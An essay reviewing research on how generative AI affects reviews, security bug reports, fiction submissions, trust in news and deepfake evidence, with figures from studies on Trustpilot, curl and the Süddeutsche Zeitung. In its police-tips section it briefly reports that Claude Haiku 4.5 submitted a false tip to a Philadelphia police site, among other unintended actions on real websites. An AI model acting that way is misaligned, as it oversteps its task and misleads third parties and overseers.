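Chatbots make honest reviews easier to write too. Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 let researchers measure the effect. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compares Tripadvisor reviews of Italian hotels with reviews of hotels in Germany and France, where there was no ban. *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026), Science Says' summary of the published study, gives results for 117,816 reviews of 4,909 hotels. ChatGPT's availability increased the number of reviews by 2% and their length by 9%, and made the wording of one- and two-star reviews harsher.

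These figures measure how much people write and in what tone, but not whether the extra reviews came from real guests or whether readers trusted them. If the guests were real, AI slightly increased the supply of honest reviews by making them easier to write, which is the opposite of what the lemons argument predicts. But a few weeks in early 2023 was little time for readers to become suspicious or for honest reviewers to become discouraged.

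*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) comes closer to measuring deception. The researchers analysed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a confirmed purchase or experience, so most people who fake reviews have to post unverified ones. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews in the week before and the week after each of OpenAI's price cuts and model launches.

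After these events, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share giving one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, or about one extra one-star review per 300 reviews, and the share giving five stars fell by 0.46 percentage points. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using the new models to attack competitors. They add that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, which would hide some of the self-promotion.

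The researchers did not observe who wrote each review or whether it was true. Better chatbots might also make genuine customers without proof of purchase more likely to complain. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other, but found no significant increase in similarity.

New models drove the change, not price cuts. That is plausible because text was already so cheap to generate. Trustpilot reviews average 33 words, and generating that many cost about a hundredth of a cent at OpenAI's March 2023 prices. Someone faking reviews probably spent mostly on accounts and ways around Trustpilot's filters.

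The measured shift is tiny, but it is a minimum because it leaves out people who were already using AI, people who took more than a week to react, and reviews that Trustpilot had removed.

### How readers treat writing that looks like AI

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera and video products through ZeroGPT, a commercial AI detector. After ChatGPT's release, reviews flagged as AI-generated received fewer votes from other users. The drop was 0.17 standard deviations in "useful" votes on Yelp and 0.14 in "helpful" votes on Amazon. The Yelp drop is about 0.9 votes, and the average review there gets 1.3.

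Part of that drop may be because flagged reviews tend to be newer and have had less time to collect votes. The researchers therefore also followed nearly 5,000 Yelp reviewers from before ChatGPT's release to after it. Those whose writing the detector flagged more often lost "useful" votes compared with other reviewers. The loss was limited to reviewers outside Yelp's "Elite" programme, whose members are vetted by Yelp staff every year. On Amazon the researchers could follow fewer than 1,300 people, and the result was not statistically significant.

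The detector is also unreliable. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews and 3% of Amazon reviews as AI-written before ChatGPT, and about 2.3% and 6% by the summer of 2023. If its error rate stayed the same, people wrote about two-thirds of that summer's flagged Yelp reviews and half of the flagged Amazon ones. Flagged Amazon reviews received more "helpful" votes than others before ChatGPT, and fewer afterwards. Honest people who write like a chatbot may therefore be losing readers' approval.

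An online experiment with 292 people tested separately how a review's text and its stated author affected ratings. Participants read real Yelp reviews or ChatGPT rewrites, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, who had written each one. The table compares ratings on a seven-point scale with those for a human review correctly described as human.

| Actual text | Described as written by | Change in "authentic" | Change in "useful" |
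|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | ChatGPT | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | ChatGPT | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| ChatGPT's rewrite | The customer | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

Readers objected to ChatGPT's writing only after they learned where it came from. A second experiment, with 587 people, tested whether readers disliked AI itself or suspected that the customer had never visited. Describing a review as ChatGPT's work cut its usefulness rating by 0.76 points. When the researchers added that the review described a "verified in-person experience", the drop disappeared. As planned, they excluded participants who didn't believe the verification, so the result applies only to readers who accept it.

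ChatGPT had rewritten real customers' accounts for these experiments, so only the labels were deceptive. The experiments show that suspicion alone can make an honest review worth less to a reader. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites other research which finds that this penalty arises where readers think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, as is now the case on most review sites.

### Fake-review alerts and buying decisions

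Telling Yelp's readers about fakes seems to have made them less suspicious of the site's reviews, though it could have had the opposite effect. When Yelp catches a business manipulating its reviews, it can put a warning on the business's page for 90 days. Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, in *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, studied 4,963 businesses that received these warnings between 2012 and 2023.

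Ratings of these businesses fell immediately. In related experiments, people who saw an alert thought the platform had more integrity. Customers who reviewed a business with an alert later wrote better reviews of other businesses.

The lower ratings don't necessarily mean that customers had become harsher, since a business's rating also falls when it stops buying praise. Nearly all the alerts date from before chatbots were common, and they marked a small minority of businesses. If alerts appeared on every second page, readers might reasonably stop trusting the site. While alerts remain rare, they separate known cheats from other businesses, which makes the remaining reviews easier to believe.

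The App Store study is the only one of these to measure sales, and its data end in 2019. More recent evidence that reviews still guide choices is indirect. Gao, Zhang and Li studied hotels listed on both Tripadvisor and Expedia after a review site added AI-written summaries of its reviews. Guests then gave higher and more consistent ratings, which the researchers interpret as a sign that guests were choosing hotels that suited them better. Summaries of worthless reviews could hardly have helped them do that, though the summaries may also have affected ratings by changing what guests expected.

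The review studies therefore find some extra negativity, probably including some deception, and a loss of trust in writing that looks like AI, but they don't find that honest reviewers are leaving.

### How checking costs can close a channel

The software project curl had to close its reward programme for security reports even though its experts could tell good reports from bad. curl is a free tool for transferring data, installed on perhaps 30 billion devices. In April 2019 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, and his colleagues launched the programme, a "bug bounty" that paid people for reporting genuine security flaws through the website HackerOne. It eventually paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

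*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security reporting was in trouble by July 2025. About two reports arrived each week. Roughly 20% were "AI slop", which usually described flaws that did not exist, and only 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others were poor reports that seemed to come from people, though Stenberg often suspected that AI was involved in those too. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between 30 minutes and three hours each. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

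Suppose that checking a report takes 3.5 hours of the team's time in total, and that the team would willingly do 50 hours of work to learn about one genuine flaw. If a share q of reports is genuine, the average report is worth

50q − 3.5 hours.

This is positive only if q is above 7%. At 15%, about curl's rate in 2024, the average report is worth four hours more than it takes to read. At 5%, it is worth an hour less than it takes to read, and the team would do better to close the channel. The team loses time even though it judges every report correctly, because it has to read the bad reports to recognise them.

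The limit on deception described earlier takes effect far too late to save the reporting channel. curl paid an average of about $1,150 per confirmed flaw. If a report costs $1 to generate, senders break even when only one in 1,150 succeeds. Checking 1,150 reports would take the team about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person.

Stenberg thought that many of the people sending bad reports honestly believed AI had found a real flaw and that they were helping. Their reports burdened the team as much as dishonest ones did.

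LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, reported on a talk by Stenberg about his attempts to stop the bad reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

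### Stories from strangers

*Clarkesworld*, a US science fiction magazine that pays for stories, faced a similar flood three years earlier. Sending a story to a magazine that bans AI writing amounts to claiming that a person wrote it, though the story itself is not testimony. The editor, Neil Clarke, interviewed in WKMS's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), stopped accepting stories on 20 February 2023. By then the magazine had received 700 legitimate submissions that month.

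Willison (2023) quotes a post by Clarke saying that another 38% of the month's submissions were spam that led to bans. Clarke had heard from other editors that magazines with higher pay and no submission deadlines suffered most, because people promoting ways to make money online recommended them. He told Quartz that none of the available AI detectors was any good.

The magazine reopened, and honest writers kept sending stories. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding those that led to bans for AI writing, or about 130 more a month than in 2024. Stories that the editors suspected of AI help, but not strongly enough to justify a ban, increased by about the same amount, so the number they had no doubts about must have stayed roughly the same.

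Clarke does not spend long investigating suspicious stories. When the editors are unsure, they reject the story and watch the author's later submissions more closely. Clarke thought that none of these stories would have been accepted anyway, so the policy probably prevented few good writers from making a sale in 2025. But it risks rejecting honest authors whose style resembles a chatbot's, or who used AI only to translate their work.

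A magazine that receives over a thousand stories a month and needs only a few loses little by rejecting a good one when another is waiting. But a software team that throws out a true security report leaves its users exposed to attack.

### Police tips and whistleblowers

Police are more like the software team, because a single true tip can solve a murder. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the incident, one of several in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm, but the police still objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

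Police can easily handle one false tip, but a large number would force them to choose which tips to follow up. Newsrooms face the same choice with whistleblowers. Forging an internal memo or a photograph of a staff badge once took some effort, but AI can now produce either in moments.

Suppose a newspaper receives 20 leaks a month, five of them genuine. Checking each takes 10 hours, and its reporters have 300 hours a month, so they can check them all. If 100 fabricated leaks also arrive each month, the reporters have time for only 30 of the 120. Unless they can tell in advance which are more likely to be genuine, they can expect to reach only one or two of the five genuine whistleblowers. Most of the genuine whistleblowers then go unheard, even if the paper prints nothing false.

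A supposed whistleblower can also post the documents on social media instead of sending them to a newsroom. Readers then see the claim before anyone has checked it. Reporters still have to check it afterwards, and a correction may not reach everyone who believed the post.

### When the flood is true

curl's bad reports had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, though AI was by then involved in nearly all of them. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and that many other reports identified real but harmless bugs. The project had stopped paying, which must have discouraged some people who only wanted money. But developers from more than two dozen other software projects told him they were seeing the same trend, so better AI tools were probably the main reason.

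The number of reports also grew. By May, Stenberg was counting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The next table uses the earlier figure of 3.5 hours per report for both periods.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 70 | 23 |
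| Hours of checking per week | 7 | 25 |

The channel turned up about ten times as many real flaws, and each took a third as much checking to find, but the total checking more than tripled. These figures understate the burden because they leave out the fix and public notice that the team has to write for each real flaw. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

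The curl team closed its security reporting channel again, this time because of reports that were mostly accurate. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would accept no security reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. A true report from anyone else had no value to curl that month, and Stenberg later recalled ignoring one sent by private email.

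The closure did not drive reporters away. Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the week after the channel reopened, one of them a confirmed flaw. This was close to the spring rate, and the backlog the team had feared did not appear. Unpaid reporters had also kept sending reports after the bounty ended, perhaps because they wanted public credit or were testing AI products. The people receiving the reports became exhausted before honest reporters stopped submitting them.

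In October the project changed its rules again. Stenberg explained that people must now report all but the most serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. He accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws before users received a fix.

These reports are clearly valuable. In *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, Paganini (2026) reported 18 security fixes in a single June release, six of them for flaws found by the AI security firm AISLE. Later that year, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

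AI tools still make mistakes that someone has to catch. In May 2026 Stenberg received a scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team confirmed one of them.

AI can also make a true report much quicker to check. In September an Anthropic researcher, using the company's scanning tool, reported one of curl's most serious flaws in years. The report included everything needed to reproduce the fault, and the team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg says that building such a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job but now takes a prompt or two. The team can check the report by running the demonstration, without knowing or trusting whoever sent it. Police can't check a tip about an unsolved murder this way, so a detective still has to investigate it.

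## Do readers turn to trusted sources or stop trusting everyone?

News readers can't test a report from a distant war the way curl's team can test a demonstration of a software flaw, but they can choose whose reports to read. If fakes make them doubt everything, they may give up on newspapers along with anonymous accounts, and careful reporting would then stop paying for itself. But if readers believe that a few sources can still tell real from fake, those sources become scarce and demand for them should rise.

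"If something — let's say trustworthiness — becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable," Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, told Nieman Lab in an article partly reproduced in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. He tested this hunch on readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid daily, with three colleagues, one of them a data scientist at the paper.

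### Two picture quizzes

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a short survey. The survey included a picture quiz, which 17,199 people completed. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of two versions of the quiz.

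About half the participants saw three pairs of news photographs and had to say which one in each pair was AI-generated. The rest saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they came from. Both groups spent a few minutes answering questions about news pictures, but only the first was reminded of AI, so any later difference between them should come from the AI quiz.

Readers found the AI quiz very hard, answering 28% of its questions correctly, compared with 88% for the geography quiz. More than a third got every AI question wrong, and only about one in 40 got all three right. Each pair of pictures contained one real and one generated, but readers could also answer "both" or "none", so random guessing would have scored 25%. Most of the detection tests described earlier offered two answers, so guessing would have scored 50% on those.

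### Less trust, more visits

Afterwards, all the readers answered questions about disinformation and their trust in six news sources. For about 6,000 of them, the researchers could also see visits to the newspaper's website and whether they kept their subscriptions.

| | Average | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about disinformation (0 to 6) | 5.6 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (0 to 3) | 2.9 | −0.02 |
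| Trust in the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF | 2.8 | −0.02 |
| Trust in the tabloid *Bild* | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Trust in Instagram | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Trust in X | 0.2 | −0.03 |
| Trust in TikTok | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Amount readers would pay for a subscription | – | −0.4% (not significant) |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site, first three days | 4.7 | +0.11 |
| Still subscribed after five months | 96.5% | About +1.1 percentage points |

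Readers became more worried and trusted every source slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the newspaper that had sent them the quiz. Trust in the newspaper fell by as much as if one reader in fifty had lowered their rating by one point.

Campante and colleagues have given two figures for the fall in trust: 0.05 standard deviations in the July 2026 presentation and 0.1 in the earlier working paper, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). They were probably quoting different measures. Trust in the individual sources fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, while an index combining all six fell by 0.09. People's scores on the index vary less than most of the separate ratings, so a similar fall is larger when measured in standard deviations.

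Readers who took the AI quiz trusted the newspaper slightly less but visited it more. Over the first three days, their visits rose by about 2.5% compared with the other group's, a rate of one extra visit per reader every nine days. The effect then faded, and from the sixth day onwards the researchers could not distinguish it from zero in any single five-day period.

The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. Readers with less interest in politics reacted more strongly, and they used the extra visits to read political and economic news, while sports reading did not increase.

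Five months later, about 4% of subscribers in the geography group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of those who took the AI quiz. That is nearly a third fewer cancellations, but a difference of fewer than 40 people. After two months the gap had been only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It grew even though the extra visits had stopped long before, possibly because many subscribers think about cancelling only when their contract is up for renewal.

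Campante and colleagues value the improved retention at €456,000 a year. They must be assuming the quiz would have the same effect across most of the newspaper's roughly 285,000 online subscribers, since 40 subscriptions are worth far less than that. Subscribers who volunteer for a survey may be unusually loyal, so the effect on the rest could be smaller.

### Weak points in the German evidence

In this experiment, 94% of the quiz-takers already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and the group gave the newspaper an average trust score of 2.9 out of 3. About half were 60 or older. Only 1,004 participants had no subscription. The results therefore show that worry about AI can help a newspaper keep its customers, but they are weak evidence that such worry can attract new ones.

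Readers also didn't say they would pay more. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average increase of more than about 1.5%. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade body, gives a more favourable result from the 2025 version of the study. Readers who struggled most with the quiz were willing to pay 3.5% more. But who struggled was not random, so those readers may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

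The researchers found no sign that people came back just because a difficult quiz was fun or annoying, whatever its topic. The rise in visits remained when they left out people who had taken other surveys on the site. In the geography group, people who found their quiz hard visited and cancelled about as often as those who found it easy. The AI quiz also didn't lead people to read more articles about AI.

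Campante (2025) registered the plan for *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* before the experiment began and listed browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes, so the researchers did not pick these measures after seeing them rise. But they did not specify in the public plan how many days or months they would count, and the effect on visits is largest over the shortest period they report.

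In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample and found that the AI quiz had no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six sources. They present this as a longer-run result. The question about concern had 1,261 responses, enough to rule out an effect as big as the original one. The result suggests that the alarm wears off, but it can't show directly whether the 2025 readers had stopped worrying, because the sample was different.

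A larger trial could settle some of these doubts. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three equal groups. One group received an email inviting them to read an article and take a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received a link to an unrelated story, and the third received nothing. The emails went out between 26 September and 1 October 2025. The registry lists no results, and the July 2026 presentation does not mention the trial.

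This design compares everyone in each group, whether or not they opened the email, which avoids relying on volunteers but dilutes the effect. If one person in ten took the quiz and it kept an extra 1.1% of them subscribed, retention across the whole group would rise by only 0.11 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small between two groups of 50,000, so even a disappointing result would not show whether the quiz works on people who take it.

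### When a trusted source gains from doubt

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a newspaper can gain readers while losing trust. In the model, readers' demand for a source falls as its errors grow. Errors are measured by their variance, which is higher when reports stray further from the truth. AI adds variance Δ to a source's reports, but a trustworthy source can limit the increase to a fraction α of that amount. Its reports still become less accurate, but by less than other sources' reports do. If α is small enough, demand for the trustworthy source rises.

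An example shows how small α might have to be. Suppose a reader follows a newspaper with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 4. The reader divides their attention in proportion to accuracy, measured as 1 divided by the variance. The newspaper has a weight of 1 and the feed 0.25, so the newspaper gets 80% of the reader's attention.

Suppose AI fakes add 4 to the feed's variance, doubling it to 8 and halving the feed's weight to 0.125. If the newspaper keeps out 90% of the extra error, α is 0.1 and the newspaper's variance rises from 1 to 1.4. Its weight falls to 0.71, so it deserves less trust than before, but its share of the reader's attention rises to 85%.

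The reader may also be able to ignore the news. The last column of the table gives that option a constant weight of 0.25, the same as the feed had before AI.

| Extra error the newspaper keeps out | Newspaper's share of attention if the reader always follows the news | Newspaper's share if the reader can also ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 80% | 67% |
| 100% | 89% | 73% |
| 90% | 85% | 66% |
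| 75% | 80% | 57% |
| 0% | 62% | 35% |

If the reader always follows the news, the newspaper gains as long as it keeps out more than three-quarters of the extra error. If the reader can give up on the news, the newspaper has to keep out about 92% to gain. Either of the original predictions can therefore come true. Readers turn to a trusted source if it stays much more accurate than the rest and they still want to be informed. If the source lets in too many fakes, or if ignoring the news is attractive, it loses readers too.

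In this example, a newspaper with few errors has to keep out a larger share of the new ones to gain, because even a small addition is large relative to the few it already makes. A newspaper only twice as accurate as the feed would gain by keeping out just over half of the new errors.

In the restaurant and bridge examples, we assumed that verified reports are always reliable. A newspaper can't guarantee this, because a forged document or a generated photograph may fool its reporters. Its advantage over strangers grows only while it is much better at catching fakes than they are.

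The German results fit the model in one respect. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the public broadcasters fell by less than 1% of their average scores, while trust in *Bild* and Instagram fell by about 6%. Readers may have expected the better sources to suffer less. These percentages are a crude guide, though, because sources with low scores had less trust to lose.

Campante and colleagues also extend the model to let outlets choose their prices and how much to spend on keeping out errors. In this version, better outlets spend more, and trusted outlets can charge more. The experiment does not support the prediction about prices, because readers' stated willingness to pay did not rise.

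### Warnings that make people doubt true stories

People who learn about AI fakes may become more doubtful without getting better at recognising them. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney produced a false news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others saw the same tools make a poem and a picture of a car built out of potatoes. A third group watched no video.

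Everyone then looked at eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI. People who had seen the Putin video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had watched nothing. Since people called about half the items fake, that is a rise of about four percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the rise was limited to the false items. Participants overall were barely better than chance at telling true items from false ones, and neither video made them better at it.

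Most people who saw the Putin video said it had scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore." The potato car produced a smaller rise in doubt that was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was not significant either. The study therefore can't show whether a warning about disinformation does more harm than learning what AI can make.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than it looks. The analysis that found it treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person for the tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly.

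Earlier research makes the result more plausible. Tulin and colleagues summarise work by Emma Hoes and others, which found that common measures against misinformation reduce false beliefs but can also make people more sceptical of accurate information. In research by Andrew Guess and others, media literacy advice reduced belief in both true and false news, but it reduced belief in false news more, so people got better at telling the two apart. A recent meta-analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay found that people are already better at recognising false news as false than at recognising true news as true.

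Extra doubt helps readers more when more of what they see is false. Suppose a reader sees 100 stories, 95 of them true, and a warning makes the reader reject an extra 4% of both the true and the false ones. On average, the reader rejects 3.8 more true stories and only 0.2 more false ones. If half the stories are false, the reader rejects two more of each, and the harm and benefit cancel out, assuming that rejecting a true story does as much harm as believing a false one. A general warning can therefore leave people worse informed when most of what they see is true. It also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss true evidence as fake.

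The Canadian and German results are compatible. The AI quiz also made German readers more doubtful and lowered their trust in a newspaper they paid for. But the German researchers could see what those readers did next, and most of the readers had a favourite newspaper to go back to. Tulin and colleagues asked people to judge single headlines and did not study where they would go for news afterwards.

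### Trust in the news outside experiments

National surveys fit the pessimistic prediction better, but they can't show how much AI has contributed. In autumn 2025, Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* reported that 28% of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, down from 31% a year earlier and 40% in 2020. The share was about 70% in the 1970s and had already dropped to 53% by 1997, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

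Politics accounts for much of the distrust. According to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025), trust in the media was at record lows of 51% among Democrats and 8% among Republicans in 2025. This gap of more than 40 points is far larger than the recent year-to-year change.

Trust is low in many other countries too. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report*. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that 37% said they trusted the news, the lowest figure since the institute began measuring in 2015. Trust had fallen in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

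These questions ask about the news in general, and people can distrust it while trusting the outlet they use. The readers in the German experiment gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* almost full marks and X almost none. If people like them see more junk elsewhere, they may truthfully tell a pollster that they trust the news less, even as they rely more on their own newspaper. The *Digital News Report*'s lead author, Jim Egan, says that people still largely trust the providers they know best.

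But their habits are moving the other way. The same report found that, for the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks than from either television or news organisations' own sites and apps. More than half of 18- to 24-year-olds had never regularly read a newspaper. Convenience may explain this better than trust does, and people can follow a newspaper they know on social media. But any general return to trusted news sites is too weak to outweigh the move to other platforms.

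Many people therefore have no equivalent of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to go back to. A newspaper's advantage over strangers, even if real, does not help someone who trusts no newspaper. That person may instead turn to a familiar commentator with a poor record, because readers choose sources they believe are accurate, and that belief can be wrong. The light readers in the German experiment already visited a reputable newspaper occasionally, yet the quiz did not make them visit more often.

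The experiment also does not show whether readers spent less time on the sources they trusted least. Campante and colleagues could see visits to the newspaper's site but not to X, Instagram or TikTok. Honest strangers would lose an audience only if the extra visits to the newspaper replaced time on social media, and readers may instead have added those visits to their usual browsing.

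## Can liars profit by calling true evidence fake?

Once the public knows how easy it is to fabricate a video, a wrongdoer caught on camera can more plausibly dismiss the genuine footage as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in a 2019 article on deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened. In the lemons argument, honest witnesses lose because readers can't tell their reports from false ones. Wrongdoers gain from the same confusion, so they have a reason to add to it.

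### How fakes weaken a true recording

Suppose 2,000 politicians are accused of taking bribes, and half of them are guilty. Genuine videos show 500 of the guilty politicians taking bribes. Fakes are hard to make, so only five innocent politicians appear in one. Of the 505 politicians on video, 99% are guilty. If fakes become easy to make and 125 innocent politicians appear in them, 500 of the 625 politicians on video are guilty, or 80%. Each genuine video is then weaker evidence of guilt, even though it is as accurate as before.

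Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the general result:

odds of guilt after the video = odds before × (chance of a video if guilty ÷ chance of a video if innocent).

In the example, the odds of guilt start even, and a guilty politician has a 50% chance of appearing in a video. An innocent one has a 0.5% chance when fakes are rare, so a video multiplies the odds of guilt by 100. When fakes are common, an innocent politician's chance rises to 12.5%, so a video multiplies the odds by only 4.

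The philosopher Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely to occur when the event happened than when it didn't. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video will exist of something that never happened, so Fallis argues that videos carry less information. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) adds that people trust video partly because it has been slow and expensive to fake.

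The loss is larger for some viewers than others. The table below shows how sure three voters become of a politician's guilt after seeing one video.

| | Before the video | After it, if fakes are rare | After it, if fakes are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal supporter | 10% | 92% | 31% |
| Undecided voter | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| Opponent | 90% | 99.9% | 97% |

When fakes are rare, one video brings all three close to agreement, but when fakes are common, the supporter still thinks the politician is probably innocent. A politician who mainly needs to keep loyal supporters therefore gains far more than the undecided voter's drop from 99% to 80% suggests.

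More footage can offset the damage. If four witnesses independently film the same bribe, their videos multiply the odds that it happened by 256, and even the supporter ends up 97% sure that it did. But as with restaurant reviews, this works only if the videos come from four separate people rather than one forger with four accounts.

The example so far assumes the politician stays silent. Whether a denial helps further depends on how many other guilty politicians deny. Innocent politicians will always call a fake video fake. If all the guilty ones call their genuine videos fake too, a denial is no evidence either way, and the undecided voter's estimate that the politician is guilty should stay at 80%. If half of the guilty ones confess, a denial becomes mild evidence of innocence, and the estimate should drop to 67%. False denials therefore work best while other wrongdoers still confess. As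 more of them deny, an innocent person who appears in a fake finds it harder to be believed, because voters can't tell a true denial from a false one.

A denial can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose a politician would lose 10 points of support by admitting to a scandal, none by denying it successfully, and 15 by denying it and later being disproved. Denying is the better choice unless the chance of being disproved is above two in three. Someone who would lose office or go to prison after a confession may have nothing to lose by denying.

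### Recordings as a check on other testimony

If recordings become weaker evidence, ordinary testimony could also become less honest. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings support trust in what people say in two ways. The obvious way is by exposing lies after they are told. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to obstruct the investigation. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon resigned.

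Rini thinks the second way matters more. People who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it truthfully, even if no recording ever appears. After Donald Trump dismissed the FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted that he might have tapes of their conversations, but later admitted he had none. Many observers saw support for Comey's account in the fact that he had spoken out knowing tapes might exist.

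This restraint could fail if people trust recordings less. Suppose a witness would gain 10 from lying about a public event but lose 100 if a recording exposed the lie, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone recorded it. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the witness would gain by lying. If people come to believe such recordings only 40% of the time, the expected loss drops to 8, and the witness is better off lying. In the bridge example, a small rise in the number of deceptive reports made honest posters give up, so a weaker deterrent could matter a good deal.

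It is less clear how much of this applies online. Rini suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became widespread, but she doesn't measure it. She also limits the argument mainly to public events, while online reviews can describe things nobody records, such as whether a diner's soup was cold. The threat of exposure works through reputation, so it restrains a minister or a police officer much more than someone posting anonymously.

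Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, rejects Rini's premise that before deepfakes, viewers of a video could see what happened for themselves without trusting whoever filmed it. He replies that viewers always relied on the people who take, edit and publish recordings, and who mostly follow shared rules about doing it honestly. He cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who points out that news photographers switched to digital cameras, whose pictures are easy to alter, without catastrophe. Their profession punishes faking pictures, so photographers didn't start doing it en masse.

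On this view, deepfakes make an already imperfect practice somewhat worse. People have long misled viewers by cutting real footage, changing its speed or giving it a false caption. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony depends on one special kind of evidence. People may be able to check different witnesses and sources against each other.

Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. A video's power as evidence comes partly from its source, so even with deepfakes, viewers can still reasonably reject a realistic video from a dubious source and accept a poor-quality one from a source they trust. Harris concedes that trusted channels aren't completely safe, since hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 others in 2020 to promote a bitcoin scam. But breaking into a trusted account is much harder than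 making a fake.

Harris is less reassuring in his later *AI or Your Lying Eyes* (2024), where he argues that general scepticism about video, like general warnings about false news, will probably make people lose more true beliefs than false ones. He also notes that many people distrust the institutions that would have to vouch for a recording.

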